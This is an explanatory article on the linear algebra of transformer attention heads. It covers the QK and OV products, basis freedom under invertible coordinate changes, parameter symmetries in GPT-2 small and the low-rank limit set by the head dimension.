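# Low-rank factored matrices and basis freedom in attention head weights

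## An attention head and its four weight matrices

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Most large language models are transformers. A transformer's attention heads move information from one token to another, each using four matrices of learned numbers called the query, key, value and output matrices. In the basic design, these matrices form two pairs, and the model's behaviour depends only on the product of each pair. Many different pairs have the same product, much as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. This freedom to change the matrices in a pair without changing their product is called basis freedom.

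This subject is mostly part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights what the network computes. Someone who finds a large entry in a head's query matrix wants to know whether it means anything or whether training could just as well have produced a different value. The same question arises when compressing attention weights or comparing two models.

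The example is GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 language models. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, according to the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* for TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's interpretability library. The vectors that run through the model have length 768 (d_model), and the vectors inside a head have length 64 (d_head). The GPT-2 defaults in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* have the same number of layers and heads and the same d_model.

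### What one head computes

The network keeps a vector for every token, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. x_i denotes the residual vector of token i when it reaches an attention layer. Vectors are columns and matrices act on them from the left, as in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

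A head first makes two short vectors from each residual vector, a query and a key:

q_i = W_Q x_i  and  k_i = W_K x_i

W_Q and W_K are both 64 × 768, so a vector of 768 numbers goes in and one of 64 comes out. The 64-dimensional space where these short vectors live is the head space. Next the head scores every pair of tokens. The score of token j from the point of view of token i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by a constant:

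s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head

For GPT-2 small the constant is √64 = 8. Vaswani et al. (2017) explained why scores are divided by it in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head. Vaswani et al. suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients are tiny, which slows learning.

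The next step is the softmax. For each token i, it takes the exponential of every score s_ij and divides each result by their total, giving a row of positive weights A_ij that add up to 1. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask first sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are 0. The table of weights A is called the attention pattern.

The other two matrices settle what moves. The head makes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j for each token, with W_V again 64 × 768, and then averages the values with the weights from the pattern:

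r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Finally, the 768 × 64 matrix W_O maps r_i back to the width of the residual stream. The head adds the result, W_O r_i, to token i's vector.

A head with d_model = 2 and d_head = 1 is small enough to compute by hand. Let W_Q = [1 0], W_K = [0 1], W_V = [1 1], and let W_O be the column (0, 3). Let the two tokens be x_1 = (0, 2) and x_2 = (1, 0). The query of token 2 is 1. The keys are 2 and 0, so the scores are 2 and 0, and the softmax turns them into attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The values are 2 and 1, and their weighted average is 1.88. Multiplying by W_O gives (0, 5.64), and adding this to token 2's residual vector changes it from (1, 0) to (1, 5.64).

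Vaswani and colleagues packed all of this, apart from the last matrix, into a single line that most textbooks have kept:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here Q, K and V hold one query, key or value per row, and d_k is d_head.

### Twelve heads, one large output matrix

A layer has many heads. The usual description, given by the 2017 formula, concatenates their results into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. In GPT-2 small, the vector has 12 × 64 = 768 entries and the output matrix is 768 × 768. This description makes it look as though the output matrix blends the heads in some complicated way.

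It only adds them. Cut the large matrix into twelve blocks of 64 columns each, one block per head. When the matrix multiplies the long vector, the first 64 columns meet only the entries from head 1, the next 64 only those from head 2, and so on:

[W_O¹ W_O² … W_O¹²] · (r¹, r², …, r¹²) = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + … + W_O¹² r¹²

Suppose two heads with d_head = 1 produce the results 2 and 3, and the output matrix has columns (1, 0) and (4, 5). Multiplying the output matrix by the stacked results (2, 3) gives (1·2 + 4·3, 0·2 + 5·3) = (14, 15). Multiplying each head's result by its own column and adding the two vectors gives 2·(1, 0) + 3·(4, 5), which is also (14, 15).

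Elhage and colleagues used this identity to treat the heads of a layer as independent parts that run in parallel and each add something to the residual stream. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) also presents the sum and the concatenated form as equal. McCormick (2025) pointed out in *Patterns and Messages* that the sum is easy to miss because ordinary code computes and adds the twelve outputs in one large multiplication, so it never holds a single head's output at full width. Programmers prefer the large multiplication because it runs faster on a GPU. The small block is better for understanding a head, so W_O will always mean the 768 × 64 block that belongs to one head.

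### The same head written with two products

Put the definitions of the query and the key into the score and the short vectors drop out:

q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

Now let x be the matrix with one residual vector per column, which makes it 768 × n for a text of n tokens. All the scores come at once, and the attention pattern is

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

with the softmax running along each row. The constant 1/8 has gone, as it does in Elhage and colleagues' version. Dividing every entry of W_Q by 8 has the same effect, so nothing is lost by leaving it out.

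The output side collapses in the same way. W_O multiplies a weighted sum of values, and a matrix can go inside a sum:

output for token i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V x_j)

The head gives the same output whether it averages the values first and then widens the result, as the code does, or widens each value first and then averages. McCormick calls the vector W_O W_V x_j a message, which token j contributes wherever another token attends to it. Elhage and colleagues write the whole head as (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x, where ⊗ means that A mixes across tokens while W_O W_V acts on each token's vector separately.

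The QK product is W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the OV product is W_OV = W_O W_V. In the two-token example, W_QK has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and W_OV has rows (0, 0) and (3, 3). The score of token 1 for token 2 is x_2ᵀ W_QK x_1 = 2, as before. The messages are (0, 6) and (0, 3), and their sum weighted by 0.88 and 0.12 is again (0, 5.64).

| Object | Symbol | Shape | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual vectors of n tokens | x | d_model × n | 768 × n |
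| Query, key and value matrices | W_Q, W_K, W_V | d_head × d_model | 64 × 768 |
| Output matrix of one head | W_O | d_model × d_head | 768 × 64 |
| Queries, keys, values, averaged values | q, k, v, r | d_head × n | 64 × n |
| Attention pattern | A | n × n | n × n |
| QK product | W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K | d_model × d_model | 768 × 768 |
| OV product | W_OV = W_O W_V | d_model × d_model | 768 × 768 |

The four separately stored matrices are the factors. In GPT-2 small, each has 49,152 entries, so a head has 196,608 and the model's 144 heads have about 28 million in total.

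These formulas leave out two parts of real models, biases and layer normalization. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, called a bias, after each of the four multiplications. Elhage and colleagues treat the residual stream as having an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so that the bias becomes one more column of the weight matrix. Each time a layer reads from the residual stream, GPT-2 also applies layer normalization, which shifts every vector to mean 0, scales it to standard deviation 1, and then applies a learned scaling and shift. All of these steps except the division by the standard deviation can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The simplest way to keep the formulas exact is to let x stand for the vectors after normalization.

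### Rows and columns

Some papers and code write these equations in transposed form. "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al.) and TransformerLens both use row vectors, so weight matrices multiply on the right. In TransformerLens, W_Q, W_K and W_V for one layer of GPT-2 small have shape [12, 768, 64], with the head index first, and W_O has shape [12, 64, 768]. Each head's matrices are the transposes of the corresponding matrices above.

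The library's products therefore look different. *transformer_lens.components*, the reference page for TransformerLens' attention code, defines the OV product as W_V W_O, with an apology for the change of order. The QK object holds W_Q on the left and W_Kᵀ on the right, although the explanatory text beside it still has the column form W_Qᵀ W_K. The library's W_Q W_Kᵀ is exactly the W_QK defined above, but its W_V W_O is the transpose of W_OV, which swaps the directions a head reads from with those it writes to. Confusing W_OV with its transpose raises no error, because both are 768 × 768.

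Some papers mix the two layouts. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the column convention for the query, key and value matrices, which appear transposed, but its output matrix multiplies rows from the right. Elhage and colleagues' table lists x with one row per token, but their formula for A needs one column per token. Checking the matrix shapes is therefore more reliable than relying on the symbols.

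### The linear algebra

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first. Multiplying any row vector by this matrix gives a multiple of (1, 2); for example, (3, 1) gives (5, 10). The QK and OV products of GPT-2 small are 768 × 768 but have rank at most 64, because each passes through the 64-dimensional head space.

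A square matrix M is invertible if another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes it. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) is invertible, and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The rank-1 matrix in the last paragraph has no inverse because it sends (2, −1) to (0, 0), and no matrix can recover (2, −1) from (0, 0). A change of coordinates is multiplication by an invertible matrix, and an invertible 64 × 64 matrix can change the coordinates of the head space without changing either product.

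An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix that preserves all lengths and angles, so it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Its inverse is its transpose. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. It sends (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1.

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, breaks any matrix B into simple pieces:

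B = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction and each u an output direction, all of length 1. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The singular values σ are never negative and are listed from largest to smallest by convention. Each piece takes the input's component along its v, multiplies it by σ, and writes the result along u. For example, the matrix B with rows (6, −4) and (8, 3) has singular values 10 and 5. It maps (1, 0) to 10 times (0.6, 0.8), and (0, 1) to 5 times (−0.8, 0.6). The rank is the number of singular values above zero, here 2. The matrix uniquely determines its singular values. If they all differ, it also determines the directions, except that a u and its v can flip sign together.

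Two measures of a matrix's size can be computed from its singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For B, the squared singular values (100 + 25) and the squared entries (36 + 16 + 64 + 9) both sum to 125, so the Frobenius norm is √125, about 11.2. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, which is 15 for B. A rank-1 matrix whose only nonzero singular value is √125 has the same Frobenius norm as B, but its nuclear norm is only about 11.2. Among matrices with equal Frobenius norm, the nuclear norm is smaller when the singular values are concentrated in fewer directions.

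### Privileged bases

A basis is a coordinate system. Elhage and colleagues (2021) call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages the network's features, the input properties it represents, to line up with single coordinates. Their example is the ReLU function, which replaces every negative coordinate with 0 and is common in the layers between attention layers. Its effect depends on the choice of axes. ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0), but if the vector is first rotated by 90 degrees to (1, 3), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1).

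"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a transformer's tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as having a privileged basis, and its residual vectors, queries, keys and values as having none. According to the paper, it therefore makes little sense to interpret the 17th entry of a query the way one might interpret a neuron.

That classification considers only the architecture, but training turned out to matter too. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why single coordinates of the residual stream stand out in trained models, contrary to theory. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update to each parameter separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the effect in a model with 12 million parameters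 and eliminated it by replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, which does no such rescaling. A privileged basis is therefore better defined as a coordinate system that either the architecture or the training singles out. Both results concern the residual stream, which all layers share, so they do not settle whether training also singles out coordinates in the head space, which is private to one head.

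## Why only two products decide what a head does

The formula for a head contains W_Q and W_K only in the QK product, and W_V and W_O only in the OV product. Changing the factors without changing either product therefore leaves the attention pattern and the output the same for every text. In a passage that McCormick quotes, Elhage and colleagues called queries, keys and values "intermediate results" in computing the two products, and added that it can be useful to describe a transformer without them.

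On this view, a head has four factors because small matrices need less computation. Elhage and colleagues write that running a head from its products would be "horribly inefficient". Each product in GPT-2 small has 589,824 entries, while its two factors have 98,304 in total.

We can choose any basis for head space without changing the two products. If the factors have full rank, this choice of basis is the only information they contain beyond the products.

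### Changing the coordinates of queries and keys

Take any invertible d_head × d_head matrix M and replace

W_K by M W_K  and  W_Q by M⁻ᵀ W_Q

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M⁻¹. Every key k_j becomes M k_j and every query q_i becomes M⁻ᵀ q_i, but the QK product stays the same:

(M⁻ᵀ W_Q)ᵀ (M W_K) = W_Qᵀ M⁻¹ M W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

Transposing the new W_Q turns its M⁻ᵀ into M⁻¹, which cancels the M in the new W_K. Multiplying both factors by M would instead leave MᵀM in the middle of the product, which cancels only if M is orthogonal. So queries and keys can share a rotation, but if M stretches or shears the keys, the queries must be multiplied by M⁻ᵀ.

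For example, suppose a head has d_model = 3 and d_head = 2, and M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying a key by M adds its second coordinate to its first. M⁻ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so multiplying a query by M⁻ᵀ subtracts its first coordinate from its second. The table shows a token with residual vector (1, 0, 1) attending to one with residual vector (1, 1, 0).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
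| Rows of W_Q | (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 2), (−1, 1, −1) |
| Rows of W_K | (1, 2, 0), (3, 0, 1) | (4, 2, 1), (3, 0, 1) |
| Rows of W_QK | (1, 2, 0), (3, 0, 1), (5, 4, 1) | (1, 2, 0), (3, 0, 1), (5, 4, 1) |
| Query | (3, 1) | (3, −2) |
| Key | (3, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Score before scaling | 9 + 3 = 12 | 18 − 6 = 12 |

In the original W_K, the first key coordinate doesn't depend on the third residual coordinate, because the first row ends in 0. After the change of basis that entry is 1, but the head scores every pair of tokens exactly as it did before, so the 0 was a result of the choice of basis.

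### Changing the coordinates of values

The value side works the same way, with its own invertible matrix N. Replace

W_V by N W_V  and  W_O by W_O N⁻¹

and the OV product becomes W_O N⁻¹ N W_V = W_O W_V. In a running head the averaging step comes between these two matrices, but N passes through the average just as W_O does:

Σ_j A_ij N v_j = N Σ_j A_ij v_j = N r_i

The new output matrix then cancels N. The table above is also an example of this, with W_K renamed W_V and W_Qᵀ renamed W_O.

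M and N can be chosen independently, and each head has its own pair. For a whole layer of GPT-2 small, the change must multiply the 768 × 768 output matrix on the right by the inverse of a block-diagonal matrix whose twelve 64 × 64 blocks are the N matrices. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) derives this condition in index notation. A matrix that mixed the values of two heads would not cancel, because each head averages its values with its own attention pattern.

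The word "gauge" comes from physics, where it refers to a redundancy in the mathematical description of a system. Several later papers use it for M and N. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), for example, calls W_QK and W_OV a head's "gauge-invariant objects". *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states the value-output half as a lemma and concludes that only the composition of W_V and W_O can be identified from a head's output.

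### Why a neuron does not have this freedom

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes of this kind across many sorts of network. It defines a symmetry as a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. The simplest example is the product W_2 W_1 X, where any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between W_2 and W_1. Most of this freedom disappears if a function that acts on each coordinate separately is placed between the two matrices. With a ReLU, the remaining symmetries are reordering the hidden coordinates and multiplying a hidden coordinate by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. With tanh, only sign flips and reordering remain.

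With 64 hidden coordinates, a ReLU layer has 64 continuous numbers that can be adjusted without changing its output, while an attention head has 4,096, the entries of an invertible 64 × 64 matrix. This is why researchers can interpret a single neuron but not a single coordinate of a query. A head's softmax is also nonlinear, but it acts on the scores, after the dot product of queries and keys.

The argument therefore depends on nothing acting on specific coordinates of the queries and keys before that dot product. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) does this by rotating pairs of coordinates through an angle that depends on the token's position. Rotations of head space must then stay within those pairs, according to *GaugeQuant* (2026). The choice of basis for the values remains free, because RoPE acts only on queries and keys. *GaugeQuant* uses this freedom to learn rotations of the value vectors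 that suit quantization (storing weights with fewer bits). The rotations themselves don't change the network's output.

### Equal products differ only by a change of coordinates

If the factors have full rank, they hold no further property that the products lack. Full rank means that the d_head rows of each of W_Q, W_K and W_V are linearly independent, as are the d_head columns of W_O.

The proof uses the fact that if a matrix B has independent rows, then the square matrix B Bᵀ is invertible. To see this, suppose B Bᵀ z = 0. Then zᵀ B Bᵀ z, which is the squared length of Bᵀ z, is also 0, so Bᵀ z is the zero vector. But Bᵀ z is a combination of the rows of B with the entries of z as coefficients, and since the rows are independent, z must be zero.

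Now let (W_Q, W_K) and (W_Q′, W_K′) be two full-rank pairs with the same product:

W_Qᵀ W_K = W_Q′ᵀ W_K′

Multiply both sides on the left by W_Q′:

W_Q′ W_Qᵀ W_K = (W_Q′ W_Q′ᵀ) W_K′

The matrix in brackets is invertible, so moving it to the other side gives

W_K′ = M W_K,  where M = (W_Q′ W_Q′ᵀ)⁻¹ W_Q′ W_Qᵀ

M is d_head × d_head. The rank of a product never exceeds the rank of either matrix in it, and W_K′ has rank d_head, so M has rank d_head too and is invertible. Now put M W_K in place of W_K′ in the first equation:

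(W_Qᵀ − W_Q′ᵀ M) W_K = 0

Multiplying on the right by W_Kᵀ (W_K W_Kᵀ)⁻¹ removes W_K and leaves W_Qᵀ = W_Q′ᵀ M, which rearranges to W_Q′ = M⁻ᵀ W_Q. The two pairs therefore differ only by the change of coordinates described above. The same proof covers the OV product, with W_O in place of W_Qᵀ and W_V in place of W_K.

Only one M satisfies W_K′ = M W_K, because the equation implies M = W_K′ W_Kᵀ (W_K W_Kᵀ)⁻¹. In the numerical example, W_K W_Kᵀ has rows (5, 3) and (3, 10), and W_K′ W_Kᵀ has rows (8, 13) and (3, 10). The formula then gives M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the same M that the example started from.

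Without full rank the proof fails, and the factors have even more freedom. Suppose the second row of W_K contains only zeros. The second coordinate of every key is then 0, so the second row of W_Q never affects a score. Replacing that row with arbitrary numbers would leave the product and every score unchanged, but in general no M would turn the old W_Q into the new one.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. Each head's M must turn the same W_K into the same W_K′, and M is unique, so all the query heads in a group must have the same M. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) gives the full argument for both the query-key and the value-output side. A layer with twelve query heads in three groups would therefore have three choices of M and three of N, while an ordinary layer with twelve heads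 has twelve of each.

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo et al., 2024) proves a stronger statement, which assumes only equal behaviour, whereas the proof above assumes equal products. The paper builds networks that take another network's weights as input. Such a network should give matching answers for two sets of weights that do the same thing, so its design depends on knowing exactly when two attention layers do the same thing. The main tool is a result about the independence of heads. If the QK products in a layer are all different and the heads' outputs add up to zero on every input, then every OV product is zero. One head therefore cannot imitate or cancel another that has a different QK product.

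From this they derived that two layers give the same output for every input of every length exactly when each head in one layer corresponds to a head in the other through some M and N. The heads can also be reordered. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats reordering as only a relabelling, unlike the continuous changes M and N. The theorem assumes that each product has the full rank its factors allow and that no two heads have the same QK product.

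Tran and colleagues consider these assumptions safe in practice, because weights start out random and random matrices almost always have full rank. This argument is weaker for a trained network, where some singular values may have become so small that exact rank is no longer a useful description. Their theorem also covers only layers without biases. In a layer with biases, a head's scores can shift in a way that the softmax cancels, leaving its pattern unchanged, so the theorem does not settle whether behaviour fixes the products of a real model.

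### Biases

With GPT-2's biases, a key is W_K x_j + b_K, and multiplying out the score gives four terms:

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ b_K + b_Qᵀ W_K x_j + b_Qᵀ b_K

W_Q and W_K now appear outside the QK product, which seems to contradict the products-only view. The extra residual coordinate that always equals 1 removes the problem. Write x̃ for the longer vector (x, 1), and attach b_K to W_K as one more column, which makes a 64 × 769 matrix W̃_K. Then W̃_K x̃_j = W_K x_j + b_K. The same step for queries gives a 769 × 769 product

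W̃_QK = W̃_Qᵀ W̃_K

whose last column, last row and corner contain the three extra terms. The score is x̃_iᵀ W̃_QK x̃_j, a single product again.

Everything proved above applies to the longer matrices without alteration. Replacing W̃_K by M W̃_K multiplies the bias column along with the rest, so b_K becomes M b_K, b_Q becomes M⁻ᵀ b_Q, and b_V becomes N b_V. The output bias b_O stays as it is, because the model adds it after W_O has already left the head space. *Same Function, Different Gradients* lists the same rules as conditions for the change to be exact, along with an unchanged mask and a network that runs with dropout switched off. (Dropout is a training technique that sets random entries to zero.)

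The value bias b_V is redundant. The attention weights in each row add up to 1, so b_V adds the same vector, W_O b_V, to every token's output, whatever the attention pattern. Setting b_V to zero and adding W_O b_V to b_O therefore leaves the output unchanged.

### Counting the freedom

In GPT-2 small, M and N are both 64 × 64 matrices, and nearly every choice of the 4,096 entries in each gives an invertible matrix. Each head therefore has 2 × 64² = 8,192 free dimensions, which is 1/24 of its 196,608 weights. In general the fraction is d_head / (2 d_model).

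A count from the other end confirms the figure. To build a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64, choose 64 independent rows, which takes 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers. Each of the remaining 704 rows must be a combination of those 64, and a combination takes 64 coefficients, which adds 45,056. The total is

49,152 + 45,056 = 94,208 = 64 × (2 × 768 − 64)

A head has two such products, which together take 188,416 numbers to describe. The factors store 196,608 numbers, and the other 8,192 describe a choice of coordinates. Including the biases adds one column of 64 numbers to each of W_Q, W_K and W_V, and none to W_O. Describing the two products also takes 192 more numbers, so the difference is still 8,192.

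Geometrically, these are directions in which someone can move the weights without changing the model. A matrix M close to the identity changes W_K and W_Q only slightly, and the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, stays exactly constant along the way. Van Nierop describes the result as a valley where one would otherwise expect a single lowest point. His count for a whole model is

2 × n_layers × n_heads × d_head² + ½ (d_model − 1)(d_model − 2)

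In GPT-2 small, the heads contribute 144 × 8,192 = 1,179,648 redundant weights. Rotations of the entire residual stream, which every layer has to share, contribute another 293,761. The total is 1,473,409, or 1.3% of the 117 million parameters that he gives for the model. He finds 0.7% for GPT-2 XL and 0.3% for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The LLaMA figure is too high because the formula counts the full query-key freedom, which RoPE reduces.

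Van Nierop proposes fixing the redundant weights in advance to avoid computing them. He argues that this would not hurt training, because moving along a flat direction cannot lead to a better minimum. The algebra implies only that such a move never lowers the loss by itself. The gradients with respect to the factors depend on the model's position along the flat direction, so training from two equivalent points can lead to different models.

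### What the choice of coordinates changes

Suppose we draw a random M and N for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and rewrite the weights accordingly. Apart from rounding errors, the new model makes the same predictions on every text. So a statement about W_Q that is true of the original model but false of the rewritten one cannot describe anything the model does. The table sorts the common quantities by whether this rewriting changes them.

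| Depends on the coordinates of head space | Does not depend on them |
|---|---|
| A single coordinate of a query, key or value | The score, the attention pattern and the head's output |
| An entry or a row of W_Q, W_K or W_V | W_QK and W_OV as matrices |
| The Frobenius norm and singular values of one factor | The Frobenius norm and singular values of W_QK and W_OV |
| The singular vectors of one factor on the residual side | The subspace that those vectors span |
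| The length of a value vector v_j | The length of the message W_O v_j |
| The angle between a query and a key | Their dot product |
| The Frobenius norm of the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_O | Its eigenvalues |

The norm of W_K alone means nothing, because an M that multiplies everything by 100 makes W_K 100 times larger and W_Q 100 times smaller without changing what the head does. The singular values of W_K also depend on M. Setting M to (W_K W_Kᵀ)^(−1/2) makes the rows of W_K orthogonal with length 1, so all its singular values equal 1, and a further diagonal matrix can turn them into any positive numbers. A few large singular values in W_K therefore don't show that the head uses only a few key directions. The number of nonzero singular values is the only part of the spectrum that doesn't depend on M.

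The change of basis also alters angles. In the numerical example, the cosine of the angle between the query and the key falls from 0.89 to 0.50, while their dot product stays at 12. The cosine similarity between two keys, a natural way to check whether a head treats two tokens alike, also depends on the choice of basis.

Changing the basis leaves the subspaces unchanged. The rows of M W_K are combinations of the rows of W_K, and because M is invertible, they span the same space. The same residual vectors therefore give a key of zero. In the example, the vector (2, −1, −6) gives a key of (0, 0) with either version of W_K. So it is meaningful to ask which part of the residual stream a head's keys depend on, or which part its output can reach, even though the factors don't single out meaningful directions within that part.

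To show how much a head moves from each token, Elhage and colleagues plotted attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, but that length depends on the choice of basis. For example, the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal length. A change of basis N with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the second is now 41% longer. The length of the message W_O v_j would serve the same purpose and does not depend on the basis. The plots may still be fair guides if W_O stretches all directions of head space by similar amounts, but that is an extra assumption about the trained weights.

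A correction to the same paper involves another such quantity. The paper measures how strongly one head's output feeds a later head's keys by the Frobenius norm of the later head's W_QK times the earlier head's W_OV, divided by the norms of the two products. A bug in the library used for the calculation moved W_Qᵀ from the front of this chain to the back. This move preserves the nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm, and it makes the resulting matrix C depend on the later head's coordinates. Changing those coordinates by M turns C into M C M⁻¹. If C has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), the M from the numerical example turns it into a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), and the norm rises from 1 to 1.41. After the bug was fixed, the measured interaction between heads was greater than the paper had first reported.

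The products still depend on the choice of coordinates for the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream throughout the model changes the entries of W_QK, and this freedom to rotate is the other redundancy in van Nierop's formula. For a head in the first layer, Elhage and colleagues remove this dependence by multiplying W_QK by the embedding matrix W_E on both sides. The result, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the score that one token gives another. Rotating the residual stream or head space does not change these entries.

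## The rank limit set by the head dimension

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a head's token-to-token matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E contains about 2.5 billion scores. Training cannot set those scores independently, because the matrix has rank at most 64, the head dimension.

The limit follows from how matrices multiply. Let A be an m × p matrix and B a p × n matrix. Row i of AB is

a_i1 · (row 1 of B) + a_i2 · (row 2 of B) + … + a_ip · (row p of B)

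Every row of AB is a linear combination of the p rows of B, so the rank of AB is at most the rank of B, which is at most p. Likewise, every column of AB is a linear combination of the columns of A, so the rank of AB is also at most the rank of A. In W_QK and W_OV, the middle size p is d_head, so both matrices have rank at most d_head.

Multiplying by the embeddings cannot raise the rank, because the result is again a product with W_QK inside it. Regrouping the factors makes this visible:

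W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E = (W_Q W_E)ᵀ (W_K W_E)

The right-hand side is a 50,257 × 64 matrix times a 64 × 50,257 matrix, so its rank is at most 64. The same limit applies to the corresponding matrix that Elhage and colleagues build for the output side, W_U W_OV W_E, where the unembedding W_U turns a residual vector into a score for each possible next token. If 64 tokens have linearly independent rows in one of these matrices, any other token's row is a linear combination of theirs, so 64 coefficients determine all 50,257 of its entries.

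### What one head can read and write

A key W_K x depends only on the part of x in the 64-dimensional space spanned by the rows of W_K. The vectors with W_K x = 0 fill the remaining 768 − 64 = 704 dimensions, and adding any of them to a token's residual vector leaves its key unchanged. In the earlier example with d_model = 3, the vector (2, −1, −6) has key zero, so adding it to (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 0, −6), which has the same key, (3, 3).

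Queries and values have 704-dimensional spaces of their own, which need not be the same one. A direction can therefore change what a head moves from a token without changing how much attention the token gets. Only a vector that lies in all three spaces has no effect on the head, and such vectors fill at least 768 − 3 × 64 = 576 dimensions. (These counts apply to the vectors after layer normalization and assume factors of full rank.)

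Apart from the constant bias, everything a head adds to the residual stream lies in the 64-dimensional space spanned by the columns of W_O. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and so not interact. The limit also means that no single head can copy a token's whole residual vector to another position, because that would require W_OV to be the identity matrix, which has rank 768.

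### From one full matrix to two thin ones

Attention is older than the transformer, and one early form had no such limit. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, worked with recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. At each step the network compared its current state h with the state h̄ it had stored for each source word. One of their three scoring rules, which they called "general", was

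score(h, h̄) = hᵀ W_a h̄

where W_a is a single learned matrix. Their states had 1,000 entries, so W_a had a million. The network then averaged the stored states themselves, without a value matrix.

Vaswani and colleagues gave each head its own short queries, keys and values. Their model had d_model = 512 and eight heads with d_head = 512 / 8 = 64, a size they chose so that the eight heads together would need about as much computation as one full-width head. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (Kuang, Amsel and colleagues, 2025) describes this as replacing Luong's full matrix with a low-rank one, which takes less computation but is less expressive.

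In GPT-2 small, two full matrices would hold 1,179,648 numbers per head, six times the 196,608 in the four factors. Over 144 heads, the full matrices would hold about 170 million numbers, more than the whole model has now. The factored form is smaller only when d_head is less than half of d_model, because the two factors of a product hold 2 × d_head × d_model numbers and the full matrix holds d_model². The factored and merged forms may also differ in what they learn, which parameter counts don't measure.

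Vaswani and colleagues also tested other ways of dividing the same width, using English-to-German translation. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, with higher scores being better.

| Heads | d_head | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 25.8 |
| 16 | 32 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 25.4 |

"Attention Is All You Need" reports that shortening only the queries and keys, while keeping eight heads, lowered the BLEU score from 25.8 at length 64 to 25.4 at length 32 and 25.1 at length 16. So the length of the queries and keys mattered somewhat, though the models with shorter ones also had fewer parameters.

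### The bottleneck argument of 2020

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) argues that the usual rule, d_head = d_model divided by the number of heads, makes heads too small. The paper compares d_head with the number of tokens n in the text.

Their first theorem covers d_head ≥ n. If the n residual vectors are linearly independent, some choice of weights then produces any attention pattern A whose entries are all positive. The construction is short. The head needs the scores

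xᵀ W_QK x = log A

with the logarithm taken of each entry. The softmax undoes the logarithm, because the entries of each row of A already add up to 1. Since the columns of x are independent, the matrix x† = (xᵀx)⁻¹xᵀ satisfies x†x = I, and

W_QK = (x†)ᵀ (log A) x†

gives exactly these scores. This matrix has rank at most n, so factors with d_head ≥ n can represent it.

For smaller heads they gave a counterexample with d_model = d_head = 1 and two tokens whose residual vectors are 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever W_Q is, so it scores both tokens equally and must give each a weight of 0.5, never 0.75 and 0.25.

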